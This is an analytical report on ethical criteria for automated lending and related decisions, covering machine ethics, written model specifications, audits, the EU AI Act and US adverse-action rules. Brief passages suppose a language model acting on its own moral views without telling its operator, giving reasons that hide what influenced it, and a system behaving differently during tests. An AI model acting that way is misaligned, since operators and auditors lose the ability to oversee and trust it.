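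Some norms are also much harder to monitor than others. The monitor can check the 30% norm one application at a time. To check that similar customers get similar decisions, it has to compare every pair of customers, which means about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 applications. A computer can quickly compare ages and incomes across that many pairs, but the check becomes slow if a person has to judge whether two families' circumstances are alike.

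The glass box can detect only violations that somebody anticipated. If the bank refuses a loan to a nurse who missed two payments while a patient in intensive care, and no norm mentions illness, the monitor will record the decision as compliant.

### Systems that recognise moral reasons

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes how Colin Allen drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then tried to buy petrol with it near the Pacific coast. The company's computer classed the purchase, almost 2,000 miles from his home, as suspicious and flagged the account. When Allen telephoned, an employee removed the flag after listening to his explanation, which the computer had no way to receive.

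Allen and colleagues argue that designers can't solve this problem just by examining their own assumptions more carefully. Hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, and often none of them can predict what it will do in a new situation. As machines act more independently, they will need some ability to assess whether their options are ethically acceptable. Allen and colleagues aim to build machines that act as if they were moral agents, and they leave open whether such machines would be genuine ones.

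Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen classify machines by their autonomy and sensitivity, as a Yale Scientific article on Wallach's work explains. Autonomy is what a machine can do without a person directing it. Sensitivity is what it can take into account, which for ethical sensitivity means morally relevant facts. A hammer has neither autonomy nor sensitivity. A thermostat has a little autonomy, because it can turn on the furnace, and is sensitive only to temperature. An aircraft's autopilot has a great deal of autonomy and hardly any ethical sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas is far more ethically sensitive, but has hardly any autonomy because it can't act on its advice.

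As machines move up both dimensions, they pass through three stages. With operational morality, the designers have foreseen the situations that matter and programmed the response, as in a lending system that sends every application mentioning a hospital stay to a loan officer. With functional morality, the machine assesses situations that nobody foresaw. Full moral agency is the stage people have reached, and many philosophers think it requires consciousness or free will. In the article, Wallach says that even the most advanced machines of the time had only operational morality. A language model that recommends leniency because an applicant was caring for her dying father seems to meet the definition of functional morality, though its judgement may still be poor.

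### Rules from above, judgement from cases

Designers can aim for functional morality from the top down, by giving the machine principles to apply, or from the bottom up, by letting it learn from cases. Principles are easier to inspect, but a machine told to do whatever has the best consequences would need a limit on how far into the future to calculate and a way to measure the results. Learning is better suited to a mixture of considerations, but is difficult to steer towards an ethical goal. Wallach expects machines to need both approaches.

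Graff (2024) doubts that either approach, or a combination, can give a machine the full moral competence of a good human being. Graff's argument concerns moral sensitivity, defined as the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. Following philosophers influenced by Aristotle, Graff argues that nobody can write this skill down as a complete set of rules, because some features that matter are unique to the people involved.

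Suppose a care robot reminds an old man to take his medicine and he refuses. Whether the robot should tell his family depends on how clearly he is thinking, how dangerous it is to miss a dose, and whether his family tends to interfere too much. A programmer might write a rule that the robot should tell them if they show appropriate concern. But people express concern in many ways, including their tone of voice and how often they visit, so the programmer would also need rules for recognising appropriate concern, and these are no easier to write.

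People also miss things that matter. Graff replies that we can correct them. If someone points out to a nurse that she ignored a patient's embarrassment, she may become more considerate in quite different situations. Adding a rule to a machine fixes only the cases the rule covers.

Another problem is that a robot trained on examples may learn the wrong rule, because any set of examples fits many different rules. Suppose the old man can't eat gluten and the robot has learned to stop him from ordering bread. It may have learned only to react to things shaped like bread, rather than to prevent harm, as its trainers believe. It would then stop him from buying a gluten-free loaf too. Graff, drawing on Wittgenstein, thinks people usually pick the intended rule because they share a biology and an upbringing, and a machine shares neither. A good record therefore doesn't establish that the machine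 will do the right thing in a new situation.

### Do language models answer the objection?

Graff discusses language models only briefly and concedes that they have learned to write well from examples, even though language use, like morality, seems impossible to reduce to rules. Graff thinks morality is harder to learn this way because a training example can contain a whole text but not everything that matters about a moral situation, such as the memories two people share.

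That difference matters a great deal in caring for the old man but much less in lending. A loan officer shares no memories with an applicant either. She works from a file and perhaps a letter, which a language model can also read.

Language models also weaken Graff's argument about correction. Graff writes that we can't ask a neural network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view. People can now ask a language model to do this, and it will often produce a sensible revision. But the revision is weaker evidence of understanding than the same words would be from a nurse, because experiments with hints have shown that models' stated reasons often leave out what influenced their answers. The correction also normally affects only that conversation, unless the operator saves it or developers retrain the model. And a model with strong moral views of its own may act on them without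 telling the operator.

A value-sensitive system must respond to relevant facts without being swayed by irrelevant ones. In Priest's experiment with consumer complaints, rewriting a complaint in another style sometimes changed whether the writer got any money. A lender could test for both requirements by taking 200 letters from applicants in arrears and making two altered copies of each. The first copy would replace a gambling habit with a hospital stay as the reason for the missed payments, and the second would change only the spelling, making it worse. The first change should often affect the model's recommendation, and the second almost never should.

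Good test results would not fully answer Graff, who thinks statistics can't establish how a learned system will behave in situations unlike those tested. They would still be useful to an operator that limits the system to one kind of decision and watches for unfamiliar cases. Graff accepts that machines following rules, perhaps with some learning added, may suit limited areas of public life where decisions should be impersonal and officials need little discretion. Graff's example is disaster triage, for which most countries already use checklists or decision trees.

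Discretion can matter in public administration too. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most had only made administrative mistakes. Some journalists and members of parliament blamed the scandal partly on officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little room to consider individual cases. In lending, most applications need only consistent treatment, but hardship calls for discretion. A language model could therefore pick out letters that describe hardship and pass them to a loan officer without recommending a decision. Picking out too many would waste some staff time, and the lender would still need to check a sample of the remaining letters for missed cases.

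### Writing the values down

Companies that develop language models now combine principles with learning, much as Wallach expected. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how to train a model with a short list of written principles, called a constitution. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second phase, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model chooses the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices to train another model to score answers, and then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

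The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is much longer and consists largely of explanations. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Otherwise, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting rules, though it grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Claude models use the document to write and rank training examples.

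OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, so that the company's rules override an operator's instructions, and an operator's override a user's. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train models to use written safety policies. A model sees the relevant policy and reasons about it before answering. Developers then remove the policy from the instructions and train the model to produce the same kind of reasoning from memory. Finally, another model that can see the policy scores the answers, and developers train the first model towards higher scores.

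A written specification lets outsiders compare what a company intended with what its models do. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from such documents and found compliance gaps of up to 20%, even with the developers' own models as judges. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found that violations were much more common on the requests where models disagreed most, so a low violation rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of compliance in hard cases.

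Anthropic's comparison of languages and the tests with opposing roles, both from 2026, suggest that training still leaves much unsettled. A general specification also can't determine how many good borrowers a particular bank should refuse to avoid one default. The bank has to set that number itself, write it down, and test whether the model follows it.

### Whose values?

The people who write these documents may have different priorities from the public. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to choose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. Among 516 people selected to resemble the population, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The 140 people who worked on AI chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did,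 and safety and performance less often.

When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly, while the AI practitioners leaned further towards fairness. Politics explained part of the difference, since 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public. People who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance. All the groups tended to favour fairness in a scenario about bank loans and performance in one about medical diagnosis.

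Most of the practitioners had responded to an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession. The survey also asked about "fairness" only in general terms, and two people who both choose it may disagree about whether a bank should equalise approval rates. Still, the results suggest that developers can't work out the public's priorities just by consulting their own values.

One way is to ask the public how the system should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. Only about half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's version did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. In 2025, OpenAI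 asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge how its models should behave. It reported that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it intends, and it changed some passages where they didn't.

These experiments show that public participation is feasible and can change what a company trains its model to do. But the company still chooses the questions and decides which answers to adopt. The public constitution also included only statements with broad support. It left out statements that put the common good above individual rights, and those that put individual liberty first, because both kinds divided the participants. A lender weighing its own losses against its applicants' interests needs an answer to this kind of question.

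Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may favour powerful stakeholders over marginalised people and future generations, who have little or no say. Counting everyone equally only partly solves this. If one adult in 20 has recently been refused a loan, a representative panel of 1,000 will include about 50 of them, and the rest can outvote them on how much a wrongful refusal matters. One technique from value sensitive design gives small groups more protection. Designers first discard any feature that even a few stakeholders strongly object to, then favour those that most people want. But the bank's shareholders are stakeholders too, and could use the same veto against every loan likely to lose money.

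A majority can also want something wrong. Van de Poel points out that some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race, which doesn't make discrimination a moral value. Stakeholders therefore have to give reasons for what they want, and designers have to be willing to reject some of it. Jakesch and colleagues likewise think surveys can inform ethical reasoning but can't replace it. For a lender, participation is probably most useful for discovering harms and objections that its staff would have missed. The lender could pay a panel of mostly refused applicants to examine its norms and a sample of its decisions, and it could publish its reasons whenever it rejects the panel's advice.

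## Do ethical frameworks and laws settle conflicts between the criteria?

A lender that consults refused applicants will hear conflicting demands. Some want a rule they can check in advance, and others want somebody to look at their circumstances. Hardly any want their own file disclosed to explain a decision to another applicant. Ethical guidelines and laws might establish which demand comes first. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) reports that over 75 organisations had issued such guidelines.

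### Where the frameworks put the three criteria

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* includes transparency among its eight general principles and states that the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable", though different people need different amounts of detail. The owner of a care robot might press a button to make it explain what it just did, while an accident investigator would need stored sensor data like that in a flight recorder.

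Predictability is not one of the eight. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) notes that the IEEE document discusses it briefly as a part of transparency. The paper classifies it the same way, because developers who understand a system can more easily prevent or correct unpredictable behaviour. That is true, but a system can still be transparent and unpredictable, like the public lottery discussed earlier, or predictable and opaque, like the secret payment rule.

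Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls reduced the main guidelines to five principles. They took four from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added "explicability", which combines understanding how a system works with knowing who is responsible for it. Transparency also has its own heading, separate from reliable operation, in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by an expert group that the European Commission set up, and in the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

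| Framework | Predictability | Transparency | Values at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Briefly, under transparency | One of eight principles | Human rights and well-being, among others |
| Floridi and Cowls | No separate principle | Part of explicability | The four principles from medical ethics |
| EU expert group | Reliability and reproducibility, under technical robustness | One of seven requirements | Fairness, privacy and human oversight, among others |
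| OECD | Reliable operation, under robustness and safety | Joined with explainability | Human rights, fairness and privacy, among others |

Counts of guidelines show the same imbalance. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena examined 84 documents in 2019 and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle. The Berkman Klein Center's *Principled Artificial Intelligence* compared 36 prominent documents and found transparency or explainability in 94% and predictability in only four (11%). Those four mostly present predictability as a sign that nobody has tampered with the system.

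*Artificial Intelligent Ethics in the Digital Era* (García-Cuesta, 2020) makes predictability a separate criterion, alongside transparency and robustness, but uses it to mean that a certified authority can test the system for unethical behaviour at any time, without notice. This does little to help a loan applicant predict whether she will be approved. None of these frameworks clearly includes Bostrom and Yudkowsky's demand that decisions be predictable to the people they govern.

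### Conflicts the lists leave open

Fixed rules conflict with attention to individual cases, such as the nurse who missed payments while in intensive care. A healthcare software company that Vakkuri and colleagues studied removed functions from its system to make it more predictable, and had so far been able to explain every faulty result. A lender could similarly stop accepting letters with applications, but the nurse would then have no way to explain that she had been in hospital.

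Disclosure conflicts with privacy and security. If an applicant saw the files of similar people who got loans, she could check whether the lender had treated her equally, but she would see their debts too. Privacy can also obstruct auditors. Mökander and colleagues point out that auditors can't tell whether a system disadvantages a protected group if they don't know which applicants belong to it. Much of this conflict disappears if an auditor examines the files in confidence and the applicant sees only her own. But in 2021 most auditing schemes did nothing to protect personal data from the auditors.

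According to the EU expert group's guidelines, making a system easier to explain may make it less accurate. Developers should record and justify such trade-offs, and should not use a system in its present form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But the guidelines give a lender no way to recognise an acceptable trade-off. For ordinary credit data, systems that are easier to explain seem to be only slightly less accurate, so the lender may not have to give up much accuracy or explainability.

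### Scoring a system by its decisions

In *Decisional value scores*, Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024) propose to go beyond lists by scoring a system on its decisions. In the simplest version, if 900 of a lender's 1,000 decisions meet some standard, the lender scores 0.9. Evaluators can compare loan officers, software, and the two working together by scoring them all in the same way.

Evaluators first have to choose what counts as a decision. Suppose a decision is transparent if somebody can produce a LIME-type explanation for it. A lender that attaches one to every refusal scores 1 if only refusals count as decisions. If every response of a unit in the lender's neural network also counts, the same lender scores close to 0, because hardly any of those responses have an explanation. Waters and colleagues leave this choice to the evaluator and recommend comparing only systems whose decisions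 were counted the same way.

For the content of decisions, they combine several values in one formula:

score = (w₁ × F) × R × (w₂ × U + w₃ × V)

U is the total benefit minus the total harm, V covers ideals such as beauty or diversity, and the *w*s are weights that the evaluator chooses. R makes any decision that violates a right unacceptable, however much good it does. F measures fairness between groups, and a value below 0.8 also makes the decision unacceptable. Above 0.8, unfairness only lowers the score.

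The lender with two groups of applicants and two scores, whose errors fell mostly on group B's good borrowers, shows how this works. F is the average of two numbers, one for how equal the error rates are and one for how equal the accuracy is. The share of good borrowers refused differs by 36 percentage points between the groups, and the share of defaulters approved by 31, which gives 0.64 and 0.69, or 0.667 on average. The lender is right about 86% of group A and 76% of group B, a difference of 10 points, which gives 0.9. So

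F = (0.667 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.78,

and the lender's system is unacceptable. But an evaluator might take "accuracy" to mean the share of approved applicants who repay. This is 90% in both groups, so the second number becomes 1 and F rises to 0.83. The system is now acceptable, though the lender hasn't changed a single decision. The 0.8 itself comes from a rule of thumb in American discrimination law that compares selection rates. This lender approves 30% of one group and 80% of the other, a ratio of 0.375, so it would fail that test badly.

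### Two case studies

Waters and colleagues tested their method by rating the transparency of three language models from 2023 and 2024. They rated how open each model's data, structure and training were, how well people could explain its output, and how freely people could experiment with it. The average ratings were 0.06 for Anthropic's Claude 3, 0.41 for Cohere's Command-R and 0.68 for Meta's Llama 2.

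The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are partly their own estimates. Their general definition also multiplies the three components, whereas the case study averages them. Multiplying the same ratings gives about 0.0002, 0.06 and 0.28. The order stays the same, but Llama 2's score goes from eleven times Claude 3's to well over a thousand times, so the size of the difference means very little. The scores mainly measure how much each company had published. This helps a researcher choose a model to study, but a higher score doesn't help a rejected loan applicant understand the decision of a lender that uses the model.

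The other case study compared judges, risk-assessment software such as COMPAS, and judges using the software. The evidence on fairness was so thin that Waters and colleagues gave all three the same value, 0.75 ± 0.25. That range includes the threshold of 0.8, so any of the three might be acceptable or unacceptable. They also left open whether using the software in bail and parole decisions violates defendants' rights. But they estimated that judges alone do better on transparency, openness to public challenge and legal responsibility (0.5) than judges with software (0.2) or software alone (0.1).

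The exercise is useful as a list of what researchers still need to measure. It has no score for predictability, and it does not resolve conflicts between the criteria, because Waters and colleagues score the content of decisions separately from procedures, which include transparency. If software releases more of the right people but nobody can explain how it chooses them, its score for content rises and its score for procedures falls, and the exercise gives no way to weigh one against the other.

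### Auditing against chosen principles

Mökander and colleagues describe a less mechanical method, ethics-based auditing, in which an auditor checks whether an organisation's conduct or its system is consistent with stated principles. The audit can cover the reasons for using the system, its code, and its effects on people. The auditor has to be independent of the managers responsible for the system, but can work for the same organisation. Audits should continue while the system is in use, because its behaviour in a laboratory does not reliably predict how it will behave with live data.

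An organisation may choose its own principles, as long as they are coherent and it can justify them. A lender could therefore choose to equalise error rates or to make a score mean the same for everyone. Mökander and colleagues think the definition of fairness matters less than whether the organisation states and defends it publicly. They also think an audit cannot rank conflicting values but can reveal choices that nobody had noticed making, such as a cut-off that a developer left at 50%.

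Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that auditing has practical limits. Companies control the information auditors need and may withhold it as a trade secret. Audit costs burden small firms most. A system can also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software reduced exhaust emissions only during emissions tests. No established institution decides who audits whom, so a company that dislikes one auditor may be able to hire another. Mökander and colleagues propose that regulators authorise independent agencies and keep the power to impose penalties.

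### One lending case, three methods

Suppose a lender with 10,000 applicants a year can use a published points system, the same system with a loan officer who reviews hardship cases, or an opaque model.

| | Points system | Points system with hardship review | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,500 | 1,450 | 1,360 |
| Applicants who can't predict the result | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
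| Somebody considers hardship | No | Yes | No |

One method is to set minimum standards, but the result depends on where the lender sets the limits. If it allows at most 1,475 wrong decisions and 1,500 unpredictable ones, only the hardship review qualifies. If it lowers the limit on unpredictable decisions to 900, nothing qualifies. If it instead raises the limit on wrong decisions to 1,500, the plain points system qualifies too, and the lender can't use the standards to choose between the two.

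Weighing always produces a ranking. Suppose each wrong decision costs £1,000 on average, counting the lender's and the applicant's losses together, and each unpredictable decision costs the applicant *c*. The total costs are

points system: £1,500,000 + 500c

hardship review: £1,450,000 + 1,000c

opaque model: £1,360,000 + 4,000c

The opaque model is cheapest if *c* is below £30, the hardship review if it is between £30 and £100, and the points system if it is above £100. Nobody knows the true figure, and it surely varies, since uncertainty matters little to someone who wants another credit card but a great deal to a couple who have given notice on their flat. The totals also don't show who bears the errors. If most of the opaque model's 1,360 mistakes fell on one ethnic group, the lender would have a reason to reject it however low its total cost.

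With public justification, the lender publishes the table and defends its choice. It might say that it accepted 90 more wrong decisions than the opaque model would make so that 3,000 more people could know where they stood. An applicant among the 90 could reply that she would have preferred the accurate decision, and surveys suggest many people would agree with her. The lender can't easily defend choosing an opaque model to make its decisions harder for customers to challenge, so having to publish its reasons would discourage that choice. But publication alone doesn't settle a disagreement between reasonable people, and a regulator or court needs the power to reject a bad justification.

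The methods seem to work best together. Minimum standards suit protections that should not be given up for any gain in accuracy, such as freedom from racial discrimination and a way to correct false information. The lender can weigh the rest, provided that it publishes the monetary values it used, so that opponents can at least challenge a figure such as £30 for an applicant's uncertainty.

### Can principles guarantee ethical AI?

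Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on principles is worth less than it appears. Two developers who agree on "fairness" may only be postponing their disagreement about what it requires. AI ethics had borrowed its approach from medicine, where a few broad principles do guide practice, but he thinks they work there only because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and licensing bodies that can stop them from practising.

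The lack of a duty to put the other person first matters most in lending. A doctor and her patient both want the patient to recover, but a lender can profit from an applicant's late fees, even if it is told to respect the applicant's interests.

Elizabeth Seger replied in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She concedes that principles are a poor starting point for writing technical rules, but thinks their main value is that they gradually change the culture in which developers work. Mökander and colleagues in effect also reply, arguing that audits can supply some of the missing methods and accountability. Mittelstadt could accept both replies, since he argues only that principles are not enough, and he proposes additions such as licensing the developers of high-risk systems. Whether principles change a culture, or audits make anyone accountable, depends on how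 organisations behave.

### Do codes and audit laws change practice?

McNamara and colleagues tested whether the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, affects people's decisions. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of workplace ethical problems. Participants told to consider the code made much the same choices as those who weren't.

Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. All six said that ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. They worried about unpredictable behaviour and about understanding their own systems, but did not call these ethical questions. They tended to leave responsibility for harm to users, though some thought that users did not need to know how the system worked.

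The study is small, and the IEEE guidelines had hardly had time to affect anyone, since their first full edition came out only that year. Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. Their evidence for greater awareness is mixed. The interviewee from the healthcare company said that strict rules covered these matters so thoroughly that the staff thought about ethics even less. That may still be good for patients if the rules are good.

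*Ethically Aligned Design* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), which shares its title with the IEEE document, reports an experiment in which five student teams had to use a nine-step method for ethical decisions while designing a product. The teams disliked the method, but it got them to discuss ethical issues and record their choices and reasons in writing. It didn't make the products more transparent, and the teams still couldn't say who would answer for harm. The researchers expected the teams to stop using the method once nobody required it.

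Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the software is used. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a low one and keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

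*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study couldn't determine how many of the others had broken the law, because the law covers only software that plays a large enough part in the hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. This could mean that the software was fair, or that employers with worse results had decided that the law didn't apply to them.

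Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. By contrast, Earnest dropped its college variable after a public authority with the power to sue had investigated the company.

### What the EU AI Act requires

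The EU AI Act sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for operators to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and security, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life. Other articles require automatic record-keeping and human oversight.

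Article 13 requires transparency toward the operator. Under a separate duty, applicants must be told that a high-risk system is involved in the decision about them, and in some cases they can ask for an explanation. The closest the two articles come to requiring predictability is requiring consistent performance, which concerns how often the system is right. A lender could meet that requirement even if applicants could not predict its decisions. The Act also doesn't specify how much accuracy a developer may give up to make a model readable. Technical standards are supposed to define what is appropriate, which leaves much of the choice to the committees that write them.

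Other laws do settle particular conflicts or determine who settles them. American fair-lending law prioritizes equal treatment across races over accurate risk estimates, and European data protection law leaves conflicts between explaining decisions and protecting trade secrets to a regulator or court.

An amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones most of the duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment among the uses affected, and Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives the later date for systems built into products. The law firm Cobalt and the Slovenian regulator AKOS describe the duties that apply sooner.

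| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Article 50 duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment and hiring |
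| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices |

A chatbot on a bank's website must therefore already identify itself as AI, while the developer of the model that refuses the loan has another year before it must document the model's accuracy. The Act also largely exempts private operators' high-risk systems already in use when the main duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could avoid much of the paperwork by introducing its model before December 2027 and keeping the design largely unchanged.

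## Do the criteria fit automated credit, pricing and work?

The EU's main duties for credit software won't apply until December 2027, but American lenders have had to give refused applicants their reasons since the 1970s. Their experience is probably the longest test of whether requiring reasons helps anyone. Shops that set a price for each customer and platforms that set pay for each job usually don't give reasons. Unlike a court or a benefits agency, these companies are bargaining with the people they make decisions about, and may lose whatever those people gain.

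### What American lenders must tell the people they refuse

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give the specific, principal reasons when it refuses a loan, closes an account or worsens its terms, or declines to raise a credit limit. The lender should usually give no more than four reasons, and it can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and it must disclose a principal one even if the connection with repayment is obscure, as in the official example, "age of automobile". But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the applicant learns little from the notice about how the lender weighed their interests against its own when it set its cut-off.

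Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, since a lender who must state a reason may hesitate to act on a bad one. It also wanted the notices to help applicants learn how to improve their credit and notice when a lender had relied on false information.

Some lenders then adopted models too complicated for anyone to identify the reasons for a decision. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, told them that the law forbids using such a model if it prevents them from giving accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. A lender that relies on an approximate explanation, such as one from LIME, must be able to check that it is accurate, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for some models. In a second circular, the CFPB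 told lenders not to rely on the standard checklist of reasons when none of them fits, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023).

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it would issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. The withdrawal didn't change the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretation, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Lenders therefore have the same duty as in 2022, but the federal regulator is less likely to check whether they comply.

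The CFPB also narrowed the discrimination law that the notices are supposed to support. A rule published in April 2026 removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because it harmed one group more than another. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, Regulation B still forbids using a neutral factor as a deliberate proxy for race or sex. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the CFPB has closed every open examination and investigation that relied on unequal effects.

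Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that people can still bring such claims under state laws and, for loans secured by housing, under the Fair Housing Act. Student loans like Earnest's are normally not secured by housing, so a case against a variable like its college default rate would now depend largely on state law. Refusal letters alone wouldn't have proved that case, because unequal effects are visible only when many applicants are compared.

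Colorado is going further than the federal government. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and let her correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Seeing the data should help a refused customer catch errors that a list of four reasons wouldn't reveal, but if the data are correct, she can't learn from them why the model refused her.

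### Are the reasons accurate?

Researchers have several tests for whether an explanation matches what a model did, and Shanklin and colleagues show that these tests can disagree. One test is whether the named factors would produce the result by themselves, and another is whether the result would change without them. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a recent default or very high card balances, and an applicant has both. A letter that names only the default passes the first test, because the default alone would have led to a refusal, but fails the second, because her card balances would have led to a refusal anyway.

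A lender also has to decide which factors count as the principal ones. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, starts from the gap between the applicant's risk score and that of someone the bank would approve. The method switches the factors one at a time from the approved person's values to the applicant's and records how much each switch adds to the risk. A factor's share of the gap is its average effect over every possible order of switching.

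In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card balances add 4 points of risk, but only when an applicant has both. Late payments add 3 points and frequent applications for credit add 2.5, regardless of the rest of the file. When the factors are added one at a time, the second of the first pair adds all 4 points. Each comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets an average share of 2 points. A letter that gives the two largest shares as reasons therefore names the late payments and the frequent applications. But correcting the card balances alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the lender had the wrong balance on file, an applicant reading the letter would have no reason to check it.

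The lender could instead rank factors by how much the score would improve if each one changed alone. That method fails for the applicant with a default and high balances, because changing either one alone achieves nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general solution, but they argue that lenders should compare a refused applicant with someone who barely qualified. Nair and colleagues illustrate their method with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Compared with that profile, an applicant's four years of credit history might seem to be a reason for the refusal, even if most people who barely qualified also had four years.

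### Do the reasons help anyone qualify?

An accurate reason for refusing credit may still not help the applicant qualify next time. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on three public lending datasets and used two common methods, LIME and SHAP, to generate up to four reasons for each refusal. They then checked whether changing any one of the listed factors could have led to approval.

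On home-equity credit data, a simple model refused 56% of applicants. Of those it refused, 41% could have qualified by changing one factor and 37% only by changing several at once. The other 22% couldn't have qualified whatever they changed. For 77% of the refused applicants, SHAP's list contained no factor that would have been enough to change by itself, and LIME's contained none for 93%. Leaving out factors that nobody can change, such as age, reduced SHAP's figure only to 70%. It was lower on the largest dataset, but still 47%.

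Some factors worked in a direction that applicants would not expect. One applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only change to her income that would have won approval was a drop of at least 581. Another had used 99% of his available credit. The model would have approved him at 66% but not at 55%, so a letter that only named "credit utilisation" could have led him to pay off too much.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing factors by the share of possible changes to each that would lead to approval. Suppose an applicant has three loans, and the model would approve her with two loans or none but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. A factor that can't help scores 0 and stays off the list.

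A lender that sent only this list might violate Regulation B, which doesn't allow it to omit a principal reason just because the applicant can't change it. It would also have nothing to send to the 22% who couldn't qualify. A letter could list both the actual reasons and the changes that would help, but the law requires only the reasons. The experiments used the researchers' own models instead of real lenders' letters, and they tested each factor separately. An applicant who fixed two of the listed problems might have qualified even if neither change was enough alone.

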